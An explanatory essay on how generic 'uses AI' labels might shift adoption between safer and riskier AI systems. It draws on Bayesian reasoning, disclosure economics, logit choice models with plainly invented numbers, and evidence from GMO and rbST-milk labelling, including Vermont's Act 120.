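# How Blanket Hostility to AI Labels Affects the Adoption of Safer and Riskier Systems

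## What is a process label, and what does the concern about AI labels claim?

An AI label is a notice that artificial intelligence (AI) played a part in a product, a service or a piece of content. Meta, Google and TikTok attach such labels to media on their platforms, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have made some of them compulsory, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues noted in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). A common form of the label mentions only AI. If people dislike anything called AI, such a label might put them off harmless systems as much as dangerous ones, and so change which systems they use.

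The notice "uses AI" could truthfully appear on both a phone camera's noise reduction, which removes grain from photographs taken in poor light, and software that sorts emergency department patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A failure in the camera software smears a photograph, while a failure in the triage software may leave a person with internal bleeding waiting for hours. The EU AI Act's *Annex III*, a list of high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage but not camera noise reduction.

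A buyer who reads "uses AI" on either product learns that it belongs to a very broad category. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most such systems pose no particular risk, according to *Risk levels*, a guide to the act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, which gives spam filters and computer games as examples. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the word "AI" to a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bikes, trucks, buses and spacecraft. Its speakers argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks.

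### Process, harm and absence

A process label describes how a product was made or how it works, not what it does to the person who uses it. Much of the vocabulary for such labels comes from food. Examples include "contains genetically engineered ingredients," "cage-free" on eggs, and the Radura, the international symbol for food treated with radiation. All three appear in *Process Labeling of Food* (2015), a review by a task force of the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST) in the United States. Kosher and halal marks are also process labels, so the practice is much older than these technologies. Messer's *Consumer Response to Process Labels on Food* distinguishes process labels from labels for ingredients, calories and nutrients.

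The "Made with AI" label that Meta began putting on synthetic content in May 2024 is a plain example of an AI process label. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta then found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted it. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is still a process label but a vaguer one.

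A harm-based label warns of a danger. Packs of raw meat in American shops, for example, carry a notice that the product may contain bacteria that cause illness if the cook mishandles it. In their work on AI labels, Wittenberg and colleagues wrote both kinds of label for the same set of images. Their process label stated that an image was "generated using artificial intelligence", their harm-based label stated that it "could mislead people", and a hybrid version combined the two. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI content in social media feeds, makes the same distinction. A platform that applies process labels has to find out how each picture was made, and it will label satire, holiday cards and forged evidence alike. Harm-based labels let it leave harmless pictures such as holiday cards unlabelled, but it must decide which pictures mislead, which is slower and more open to dispute.

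A free-from label is a voluntary statement that the maker did not use a particular process. Milk labeled "rbST-free", for example, comes from cows that did not receive rbST, a synthetic growth hormone that raises milk yield. An AI counterpart is the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, which writers use to certify that a human wrote the text of a book. Such labels are becoming more common in publishing, film, music and advertising, as Hecker reported in *El sello de calidad que crece ante el avance de la IA* (2026).

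A free-from label invites comparison with the products beside it, and that comparison can mislead even when the label is true. According to CAST's summary of US Federal Trade Commission guidance on environmental marketing, a truthful "free of" claim may still be deceptive if the product contains something else that poses the same or a similar risk. A health manual by a careless human author could truthfully be labelled "human-written" and still give dangerous advice.

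A process label can still indicate risk. If manufacturers used a certain process only in dangerous goods, its name would work as a warning. Whether "AI" can work that way depends on how often the label appears on risky systems compared with safe ones.

### Qualities a buyer cannot check

Economists, including those at the USDA Economic Research Service, classify product attributes by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search attribute, such as price, before buying the product, and an experience attribute, such as taste, by using it. They cannot judge a credence attribute even after use. For example, someone who has finished a bottle of olive oil still cannot tell whether it was extra virgin. *Contesting fake news* (2025) uses the term "label credence goods" for goods with credence attributes and builds its market model around them.

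Noise reduction in a camera is largely an experience good, because the owner can judge it by looking at the photograph. A patient who waited forty minutes and recovered cannot tell whether the triage software ranked her correctly. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) counts fairness, privacy protection and safety against rare threats among the credence attributes of AI systems. Outsiders can detect these only as trends over many cases, so an organisation with ten thousand patient records might see what no single patient can. The paper also describes "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. One of these is how thoroughly a developer tested a system before releasing it. How something was made generally belongs in this class too, so people who want to know whether AI was used to make a text or picture often depend on somebody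 telling them.

An honest label turns a hidden attribute into one that a buyer can read off the package. An AI label reveals only that AI is involved and leaves accuracy, bias and testing hidden, so the buyer infers the rest. CAST borrows a model of this inference from Steenkamp, who studied how shoppers judge quality. In this model, shoppers combine a visible cue with a belief they already hold to form an expectation. For example, someone who believes that dark meat is less fresh will expect a dark steak to be less safe. Similarly, someone who believes that AI is unreliable will expect a product labeled "uses AI" to be unreliable, and the label gives no reason to expect anything different of AI in a camera than of AI in an emergency department.

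### The concern in four premises

In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani (2026) argues that "AI-generated" labels on media content reduce a complicated creative process to a yes or no and give no information about whether the content is true. They may also stigmatise legitimate uses of AI tools and encourage misplaced trust in unlabelled content. A version of this concern can be extended from pictures and articles to AI systems in general.

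1. People dislike "AI" as such.
2. Labels trigger that dislike.
3. The dislike does not follow actual risk.
4. So adoption of safer systems falls at least as much as adoption of riskier ones.

To find out whether people dislike AI as such (blanket hostility), a researcher has to keep the system the same and change only its name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) does this with a decision-making system. If people have a blanket hostility to AI, they should rate the system lower when it is called "AI", across many kinds of task. If the name makes no difference, or matters for hiring decisions but not for route planning, then people object to something narrower. Opinion polls about "AI" in general are weaker evidence than they look, because a respondent who says she distrusts AI may be thinking of deepfakes and may be happy with the AI in her camera.

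Testing whether labels trigger the dislike requires a randomised comparison of identical products with and without the label. The label penalty is the resulting fall in trust, purchase or use. It can be zero even among people who detest AI, because they may overlook the label, already know about the AI, or complain but buy the product anyway. Wittenberg and colleagues asked separately whether people believed a post and whether they would share it, since a label could change one and not the other. But they recorded what people said they would do, and purchases or clicks would be better evidence.

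Testing whether the dislike follows risk is harder. An experiment needs at least two systems that carry the same label but differ in actual risk, and a measure of that risk that doesn't come from the participants. The premise holds if the label penalty is about the same for both systems or larger for the safer one. If the penalty is larger for the riskier system, the premise fails, because people are distinguishing between the systems even though the label doesn't help them do so. Much otherwise careful work can't test this. For example, Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading, so their design has no harmless images to compare.

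Actual risk means the rate and severity of the harm a system causes, which is close to the AI Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Perceived risk is how dangerous people think the system is. The two can differ for reasons other than ignorance. CAST cites work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that two qualities drive much of the public response to a hazard: dread of a catastrophe, and the sense that the hazard is unknown or slow to show itself. Control matters too. For example, a traveller may fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. Sometimes the qualities that make a system seem dangerous accompany a high actual risk. A triage system is frightening, outside the patient's control and capable of killing someone, so its perceived and actual risk might match quite well.

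Actual risk is also hard to determine. Legal categories are a convenient stand-in, but Annex III sorts systems by what people use them for, so a listing indicates how bad a failure could be but not how often a particular tool fails. A well-tested triage system might harm fewer people than a carelessly built, unlisted health chatbot.

The third premise is a claim about the pattern of people's dislike, and it can be true whether or not the dislike is reasonable. In *Preferences for Processes*, Kysar (2004) examined the practice in trade law and consumer regulation of dismissing information about a process unless the process leaves a trace in the finished product. He argued that this test is too narrow. Shoppers may care about the workers who made a shirt or the animals that suffered for a cosmetic, even though a shirt from a sweatshop is no more dangerous to wear. By the same reasoning, a reader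 who refuses AI-written novels because she wants novelists to earn a living is making no mistake, even though her refusal does not follow risk.

The last step, to adoption, does not fully follow from the other three, because people can act on a dislike only where they have a choice. A phone owner can switch a feature off, but a patient on a stretcher does not choose the hospital's software, and the hospital manager who did choose it may never have looked at a consumer label. If low-stakes products are the easiest to refuse, safer systems would lose more users than riskier ones even if people disliked both equally. Comparing the uptake of safer and riskier systems before and after a labelling rule, or with and without a label, would test this conjecture.

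"At least as much" also needs a unit. Suppose 80,000 people use a safer system and 20,000 use a riskier one. If each system loses 10,000 users because of a label, the riskier system's share of all users drops from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The premise is therefore worrying only if it means that the safer system loses at least as large a fraction of its users as the riskier one does.

### Less AI, a worse mix, more harm

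Even with that settled, the conclusion could mean any of three outcomes, and arguments about labels often shift from one to another. The first is less use of AI overall. The second is a worse mix, in which riskier systems make up a larger share of the AI that people still use. The third is more harm in total. That depends on the outside option, meaning what people use instead when they turn down an AI system, whether a human, older software or nothing. None of the four premises covers this.

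An example with invented numbers shows the difference between them. Suppose the safer system has 80,000 users, as before, and harms 1 in 1,000, while the riskier one has 20,000 users and harms 1 in 100. Everyone who gives up AI moves to the outside option, which harms 1 person in 1,000 in one version of the example and 1 in 200 in the other.

| | Safer system, users | Riskier system, users | Riskier share of AI use | People harmed, outside option 1 in 1,000 | People harmed, outside option 1 in 200 |
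|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 280 | 280 |
| Both lose a quarter of their users | 60,000 | 15,000 | 20% | 235 | 335 |
| Safer loses half, riskier a tenth | 40,000 | 18,000 | 31% | 262 | 430 |

AI use falls in both labelled cases. When both systems lose a quarter of their users, the premise about adoption holds because the losses are proportionally equal, but the mix does not change. Total harm then falls if the alternative is safe and rises if it is not. In the bottom row the mix is clearly worse, but with a safe alternative fewer people come to harm than before the label existed. The 40,000 who gave up the safer system face the same risk as before, while among the 2,000 who gave up the riskier one, 2 come to harm instead of 20. A study that finds a label penalty therefore shows at most the first outcome, lower AI use. To show the third, greater total harm,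 researchers would also need to know what the patient would have had instead of the triage software, perhaps a tired nurse with a paper checklist, and how often that goes wrong.

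## When does a label tell people anything about risk?

People can learn about a system's risk from a label if the label appears at different rates on high-risk and low-risk systems, whatever its wording. Even a severe warning wouldn't help people distinguish riskier systems from safer ones if every system carried it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a label should move a buyer's estimate. Take the share of all systems that are high-risk, multiply it by the share of high-risk systems that carry the label, and divide by the share of all systems that carry it. The result is the probability that a labelled system is high-risk. With H for "high-risk", L for "labelled" and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule is

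P(H | L) = P(L | H) × P(H) ÷ P(L)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are high-risk. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples that follow, are illustrative.) If the law requires a label on all 1,000, 200 of the labelled systems are high-risk, so a buyer who sees the label should still estimate a 20 per cent chance that the system is high-risk.

Now suppose that the label appears on 90 per cent of the high-risk systems and 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. It is then on 180 high-risk systems and 80 low-risk ones, so 69 per cent of the 260 labelled systems are high-risk. A missing label is also informative, because it lowers the estimated chance that a system is high-risk to 2.7 per cent (20 of the 740 unlabelled systems).

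| High-risk systems with the label | Low-risk systems with the label | Chance that a labelled system is high-risk | Chance that an unlabelled system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% | (none unlabelled) |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 80% | 23% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% | 56% |

The bottom row might describe a labelling law that careful developers obey and many careless ones ignore. Under such a law, the label is a sign of safety, and buyers who avoid labelled products choose the more dangerous ones.

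The result for a universal label does not depend on the one-in-five figure. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, and shows that this happens exactly when the signal is equally likely at every level of quality. So someone who thinks that nine in ten AI systems are dangerous has no reason to change her mind when she sees a label that all of them carry.

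A universal AI label doesn't distinguish one AI system from another, but it does separate AI from everything else, which can matter to somebody who didn't know that AI was involved. Suppose that half of all insurers use AI to decide claims, and that 20 per cent of these AI systems are high-risk, compared with 5 per cent of the older procedures that the other insurers use. A customer who knows only this should put the chance that her insurer's procedure is high-risk at 12.5 per cent. If she then reads that her insurer uses AI, she should raise it to 20 per cent, so she is right to be more worried because of the label alone. If AI were safer than the procedures it replaced, she should be reassured instead. Buyers can also use what they know about the product. Someone who reads "uses AI" on a camera can guess the stakes from the fact that it is a camera.

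### Over-warning

In the third row of the table, the label appears on 95 per cent of high-risk systems and 80 per cent of low-risk ones. It misses few high-risk systems, but seeing it raises the estimated chance that a system is high-risk only from 20 to 23 per cent. This is over-warning, in which so many low-risk systems carry the label that it does little to distinguish the high-risk ones.

Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, describe how people learn to ignore a notice that announces both wolves and puppies when puppies are far more common, and go on ignoring it when there is a wolf. In the example above, labelled puppies outnumber labelled wolves by more than three to one. The paper's cases include cigarette labels, mercury in seafood and California's chemical warnings. It argues that a warning should let people judge roughly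 how large a risk is, or at least tell a serious risk from a mild one.

Early American warnings came closer to that standard. Robinson and colleagues recount that the Federal Caustic Poison Act of 1927 covered a dozen of the most toxic chemicals. A shopper who saw such a warning could assume that the contents were much more dangerous than those of a bottle without one.

Ignoring an over-used warning is fairly sensible, since a difference of three percentage points is seldom worth a change of plan. But buyers who already dislike what the label names may avoid everything that carries it. The label is equally uninformative in both cases, but it affects adoption only when people act on it, and these buyers would reject safe and dangerous systems alike.

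### Why a careful developer might stay silent

Developers could supply the information that a bare AI label leaves out, and those with good safety records seem to have good reason to. Economists have worked out in some detail how a market changes when sellers can prove their quality.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of a market where sellers can't prove quality, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a lemon, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

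Akerlof gives an example in which this process destroys the market. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars whose quality is below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so they are worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer on average, and nobody buys.

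A person who knows only that a product uses AI likewise judges it by the average for AI, so a developer who spent a year on testing gets the same credit as one who spent a week. Akerlof observes that in such markets, most of the return to good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. This can happen without any hostility to AI, as long as buyers can't tell one system from another.

According to Akerlof, guarantees, brand names and licences all help when buyers can't judge quality. A brand lets a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere, but only if she knows that the product failed her. With a credence attribute such as safety, she may never find out. For the same reason, warranties are uncommon for professional services and almost unheard of for hospital care, as Dranove and Jin noted in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

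The outlook is much better if sellers can prove their quality. Suppose that four developers of AI symptom checkers know that their systems harm 1, 2, 6 and 11 users in 1,000. If none of them publishes its rate, buyers assume the average of 5 for each. The developer with a rate of 1 therefore gains by publishing. The other three now average 6.3, so the developer with a rate of 2 publishes too, and the average for the last two rises to 8.5. The developer with a rate of 6 then gains by publishing as well, and buyers can infer that the last developer is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

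In Milgrom's proof, a salesman may hide facts about his product but can't lie about them. He will never choose a report that gives the buyer a lower opinion than the full facts would, because he could show her the facts instead. So her estimate is never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so they can't sometimes be too high if they are never too low. They must be right every time, which means the salesman hides nothing relevant. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

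Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for this result. Several of them fail when buyers punish the disclosure itself, as buyers who dislike AI would if a published safety record revealed that a product uses it.

| Condition for unravelling | Does it hold when buyers punish the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. It costs sales |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality | No, for buyers who refuse all AI |
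| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No. Being free of AI counts as well as being safe |
| Buyers are alike | No, if only some of them dislike AI |
| Buyers judge silent products correctly | Doubtful. Silence could mean no AI, safe AI or dangerous AI |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Doubtful. One disclosure may change their view of all AI |
| Sellers know the quality of their own products | Unaffected, but often untrue of AI anyway |
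| Sellers don't act strategically towards competitors | Unaffected, but often untrue where there are few sellers |

Blanket hostility discourages disclosure most directly by making it costly. Suppose that buyers treat any symptom checker known to use AI as if it harmed 3 more users in 1,000 than it does. The developers whose rates are 1 and 2 would appear to have rates of 4 and 5 if they published, which is still better for them than staying silent. The developer whose rate is 6 would appear to have a rate of 9, so it would rather stay silent and be grouped with the worst developer, at an average of 8.5. With a penalty of 8, all four stay silent, because even the safest would appear to have a rate of 9 if it published and 5 if it didn't. Dranove and Jin trace the general result to Grossman and Hart and to Jovanovic, who showed that if disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold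 of quality disclose. A moderate dislike of AI would therefore silence the middling developers, while the safest would still disclose.

Buyers may also not be suspicious enough when a seller discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and the informed players predicted this quite accurately. Buyers of AI products would probably do no better, since they rarely get such feedback and may not even know that a product uses AI.

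Good sellers may also stay silent when buyers value different things. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers weigh them differently, a firm may conceal its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. According to Dranove and Jin, one reason is that better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which increases competition and cuts profits.

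Companies in an industry may all prefer to stay silent if disclosure would lower buyers' opinion of everything the industry sells. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. Some are less harmful than others, but no manufacturer wants to advertise this because the comparison reminds smokers that all cigarettes are harmful. A developer who announces that its triage software endangers only 1 patient in 1,000 may similarly make the public aware that triage software in general can endanger patients.

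A compulsory AI label could remove one of these obstacles. If all four developers have to state that they use AI, they all suffer the penalty whether or not they publish a harm rate. Publishing then adds no further penalty, so unravelling can start again. This is an argument for requiring even a bare AI label, although it works only if developers have measured their harm rates and somebody can verify them. A law that required developers to publish their harm rates might discourage them from measuring those rates. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work on this problem and give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

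### How a penalty changes what people use

Suppose someone with a rash can use a well-tested AI symptom checker, use a carelessly built AI chatbot, or call a pharmacist. The pharmacist is the outside option. A label that puts people off AI will lead some of them to call the pharmacist, and it may also lead some to switch from one AI system to the other.

The logit model is a simple way to calculate such movements. Daniel McFadden developed it for choices among a few distinct options, such as travelling by car, bus or train, and shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on such choices. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), earlier models by psychologists treated choice itself as partly random. McFadden assumed instead that each person picks the option with the highest utility, meaning its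 overall value to that person, and that the apparent randomness comes from what the researcher can't observe. Utility has a part v that is common to similar people and a personal part that the researcher doesn't see. Under a particular assumption about how the personal parts vary, the share of people who choose option i is

share of i = e^v(i) ÷ (sum of e^v over all the options)

If the safe and risky AI systems each have a utility of 1 and the pharmacist has a utility of 0, the sum is e¹ + e¹ + e⁰, or about 2.72 + 2.72 + 1 = 6.44. Each AI system then gets 2.72 ÷ 6.44, or 42 per cent of people, and the pharmacist gets 16 per cent. If the safe system harms 1 user in 1,000, the risky one 10, and the pharmacist 3, average harm is 0.42 × 1 + 0.42 × 10 + 0.16 × 3, or 5.1 per 1,000 people.

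The label penalty lowers the utility of each system it affects by 1. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a worse outside option, perhaps an internet forum, that harms 8 in 1,000.

| Penalty of 1 on | Safe AI | Risky AI | Outside option | Harm per 1,000 (outside option harms 3) | Harm per 1,000 (outside option harms 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 42% | 42% | 16% | 5.1 | 5.9 |
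| Both systems | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Safe system only | 21% | 58% | 21% | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Risky system only | 58% | 21% | 21% | 3.3 | 4.4 |

A universal label that people dislike penalizes both systems. Both lose users, but the ratio of safe to risky AI stays at one to one because the penalty multiplies both numerators by the same factor. An ideal risk label would penalize only the risky system, which gives the lowest harm in both columns. The penalty might fall on the safe system alone if its developer labels honestly and the careless developer hides its use of AI.

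With an outside option that harms 3, the universal label actually reduces harm, from 5.1 to 4.7. To see when it does the opposite, write s for the share of people who use either AI system, A for the average harm among them and O for the harm of the outside option. Total harm is

s × A + (1 − s) × O

An equal penalty lowers s but leaves A unchanged, because the mix of AI systems stays the same. Total harm therefore changes by the fall in s multiplied by (O − A), so it rises only if the outside option is more harmful than the average AI system in use. Here A is 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10. Total harm falls when the outside option has a harm of 3, but when that harm is 8, the total rises from 5.9 to 6.3, as the last column shows.

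The average, A, must weight each system by its number of users. In the earlier example, where the safer system had 80,000 users and the riskier one 20,000, A is only 2.8 per 1,000. The more popular the safer system is, the more easily an equal penalty does harm.

Small differences in the penalty matter a good deal. With the outside option at 3 and the penalty on the safe system at 1, total harm ends up higher than it started whenever the penalty on the risky system is less than about 0.76. A label that penalizes the risky system three-quarters as much as the safe one therefore leads to slightly more total harm than no label.

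### When the constant ratio fails

The logit model assumes the constant ratio, and this assumption can produce absurd predictions. Betancourt (2026) explains the standard counterexample in *Discrete Choice Modeling*. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and that the bus company then adds an identical red bus. The model keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus passengers at one to one and treats the two buses as equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. This means some drivers would switch to the bus just because it came in a second colour. Much more plausibly, half of commuters would still drive and the bus passengers would divide between the two colours.

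Bierlaire's *Nested logit* uses the same paradox to introduce a model that groups similar options together, so that people switch more readily within a group than between groups. Suppose the two AI systems form such a group, with a similarity parameter of 0.5 (a value of 1 gives the ordinary logit). An equal penalty on both still doesn't change the ratio of their users. But a penalty on the safe system alone does more harm than in the ordinary model. The risky system gains 84 per cent of the users the safe one loses, compared with 73 per cent in the ordinary model, and total harm rises from 5.0 to 7.4. A penalty on the risky system alone is also more effective, and cuts harm to 2.3. Labelling the right system therefore matters more when the two are closer substitutes.

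In other cases the safe system may resemble the outside option more than it resembles the risky system, as with a cautious symptom checker that only displays the pharmacist's own leaflets. If it is grouped with the pharmacist, again at 0.5, an equal penalty does shift the mix towards the risky system. The safe system falls from 45 to 29 per cent of people, while the risky one falls only from 48 to 41 per cent. Total harm now rises if the outside option harms more than 3.7 in 1,000 people, compared with the 5.6 that the average AI system harmed before the penalty.

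The same thing can happen when the two systems do different jobs and nobody chooses between them. Suppose that half of phone owners use an AI photo filter, and that 95 per cent of people who can't afford a doctor use an AI health chatbot. In separate logit models for the two choices, the same penalty of 1 cuts use of the filter from 50 to 27 per cent and use of the chatbot from 95 to 87 per cent. The filter loses nearly half its users and the chatbot loses about 8 per cent of its users, because people who can't afford a doctor have so few alternatives.

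## How did labels affect genetically engineered food and hormone-treated milk?

The label penalties in the last section were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for food. They published nearly a thousand articles on consumer attitudes to genetically engineered (GE) food between 1995 and 2016, according to *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020). Two of the closest precedents for a bare AI label are labels on GE food, which shoppers mostly know as GMO food (for "genetically modified organism"), and on milk from cows given the growth hormone rbST. Each label named a process that many people disliked, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found no difference in safety between foods made with and without it.

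### What people say they would pay

In most of this research, people say what they would pay for two versions of a food, or bid for both in a laboratory. They offer much less for the genetically engineered (GE) version. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and puts the average premium for non-GMO food above 40 per cent. CAST cites one of the two, by Lusk and colleagues (2005), which covered 57 foods in 12 countries, and reports that people would pay 23 to 28 per cent less for the GE version. CAST's figure is lower partly because it is a percentage of the non-GE price. A 28 per cent discount from that price is the same gap as a 39 per cent premium over the GE price.

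The estimates behind these averages vary widely. The other meta-analysis, by Dannenberg and colleagues (2009), covered 51 studies and found that much of the variation came from how researchers asked people what they would pay. A premium of 40 per cent therefore partly reflects the survey method. Survey respondents compare two products that differ in one respect, read the label because a researcher shows it to them, and don't spend any money when they answer.

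The wording of a label also affects how much people will pay. Liaukonyte and colleagues (2013), whose work CAST describes, tested labels for seven ingredients and practices, including GMOs, growth hormones, antibiotics and trans fat. People who saw a "contains" label would pay 67 per cent less on average than people who saw no label. When the researchers added favourable information about the process, this difference disappeared. CAST also notes that "contains" labels generally lower what people will pay by much more than "free of" labels raise it.

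Two other results in CAST's review suggest that the dislike doesn't follow risk. Costanigro and Lusk (2014) found that the words "ethylene ripened" on fruit provoked about as much aversion as a GE label. Ethylene is a hormone that occurs naturally in fruit, and people rely on it when they leave a banana in a fruit bowl to ripen. In an online survey by Lusk and Murray (2015), 80 per cent of respondents supported compulsory labels on food that contains DNA, which includes almost anything that was once alive. The people in both studies seem to have reacted to a technical word rather than to a danger, and blanket hostility to "AI" would work the same way. The comparison is limited because few shoppers had any experience of "ethylene ripening" under that name, whereas many people who read an AI label have used AI and have some idea of what it does well and badly.

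### How hormone-treated milk left the shops

A free-from label can lower demand for products that don't carry it. Kanter, Messer and Kaiser (2009) asked staff and students at Cornell University to make auction-style bids for milk, and varied the order in which they presented the different kinds. People who had already met the rbST-free milk would pay 33 per cent less for conventional milk than people who had not, according to CAST. The conventional milk was the same in both cases and carried no new label. (Messer chaired the CAST task force and Kaiser was a member of it, so on this point the review relies on its own authors' work.)

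Much of the 33 per cent average penalty came from people who refused conventional milk at any price. An average doesn't show whether buyers refuse a product or mildly dislike it, which affect adoption differently. If every buyer values a product a third less, the seller can keep them all by cutting the price. If a third of buyers refuse it outright and the others don't care, the average bid falls by the same amount, but no discount will bring back the buyers who refuse. The logit model in the last section describes a uniform drop in value better than outright refusal by some buyers.

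Supermarket sales showed a milder reaction to labels than the experiment did. Bernard and Mathios (2005) found from checkout records that shoppers paid 26 cents a gallon more for rbST-free milk and 73 cents more for organic. Dhar and Foltz (2005) estimated that having both available alongside conventional milk was worth $2.53 billion to consumers. Shoppers who minded the hormone paid a little extra to avoid it, and the others could buy the cheaper milk. CAST cites both studies as evidence that process labels can create value.

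That choice then largely disappeared. CAST, drawing on Runge and Jackson (2000), reports that some food retailers began to stock milk labelled "rbST free" after the FDA approved the hormone. Customers contacted large chains, including Walmart, Kroger and Publix, because they feared the milk there might contain growth hormones and be unsafe. The chains told their suppliers they would no longer buy milk from treated cows. Processors had to keep the two kinds of milk separate from farm to carton, which added to the price. Starbucks and Dean Foods, the largest American milk distributor, later rejected the hormone as well. By 2015 virtually all fluid milk sold in the United States came from untreated cows, although the hormone was still legal.

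CAST blames the labels for this outcome, and it may be right. But there is no similar market without labels to compare this one with, and press coverage or campaigns might have led the chains to the same decision. The account does show how a product can disappear without a large average penalty. A supermarket that can buy a close substitute for slightly more money has little reason to argue with its most worried customers. For AI, hospital managers, school boards and app stores would make the equivalent decisions. If a hospital drops its triage software after a dozen complaints, it removes the software for every patient, including those who would have been happy with it.

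Some state governments tried to restrict the free-from label instead. Pennsylvania's agriculture department proposed a ban in 2008 but dropped it the next year after a public backlash. It allowed the label if the carton also carried the FDA's statement that nobody had shown a significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows. In 2010 a federal appeals court struck down a similar ban in Ohio.

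### Vermont's month of compulsory labels

The milk label was voluntary. Vermont was the only American state to put a compulsory GE label into force. Its Act 120, which took effect on 1 July 2016, required packaged foods with more than 0.9 per cent GE ingredients by weight to carry a plain statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". Restaurant food, meat and dairy products were exempt. Later that month, a new federal law overrode Act 120 and replaced it with a national standard, which became compulsory in 2022. The national rule is looser. Penn State notes that its threshold is 5 per cent and that manufacturers can use a scannable code instead of a written statement.

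Vermont's labeling law was an untidy experiment. Thomas and colleagues describe a six-month grace period for old stock and a year's protection from lawsuits, so manufacturers who expected Congress to step in had reason to wait. Some stopped shipping to Vermont, and local news reports said that Price Chopper, a major grocery chain, would lose at least 3,000 products. General Mills, Kellogg's and several other manufacturers went further than the law required, announcing in March 2016 that they would label GE products nationwide.

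From that spring, a shopper in Ohio could find the same words on a cereal box as a shopper in Vermont. According to Adalja and colleagues' draft, the companies did little to publicize the labels, the print was inconspicuous, and few people outside Vermont knew the labels existed. A comparison between Vermont and other states therefore mostly measures the effect of the law itself and the attention it drew to the labels, rather than the difference between labelled and unlabelled food.

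### Did opposition fall?

In the best-known result from Vermont, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found that the label reduced opposition to GE food by 19 per cent (*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*). In *GMO labels not as bad as I thought*, Lusk recalls that he remained doubtful after Kolodinsky presented her Vermont data at a conference. The two economists had different views about whether GMOs were desirable, but they decided to combine their data. This gave them 7,871 responses, 2,755 from telephone interviews in Vermont and the rest from online surveys elsewhere in the country. Three rounds of responses came from before the labels and two from after.

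The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont. This removes the effect of anything that shifted opinion equally in both places. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the most hostile. Vermont's average fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.28 points.

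One problem is that the surveys asked different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said how concerned they were that genetically modified food posed a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks. Subtraction corrects for this if one question simply gets higher scores than the other, but not if the same event changes the two answers differently. For example, a Vermonter who can now avoid GE food might stop opposing its sale but still be just as worried about eating it. Popular Science's *Labeling GMOs might not actually make them seem scarier* similarly suggested that residents might feel less strongly because GMOs now seemed easier to avoid.

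A fall of 0.28 points is only about 8 per cent of Vermont's average score after labelling. The 19 per cent figure comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends over time. The estimated fall in this model is 0.594 points, which Kolodinsky and Lusk divided by 3.077, the model's predicted score for Vermont after labelling. But percentages mean little on this scale because its numbers are arbitrary. If the answers had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same change in opinion would have been a fall of 29 per cent.

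The results of the individual surveys are more revealing than either estimate.

| Survey | Vermont, opposition | Rest of US, concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
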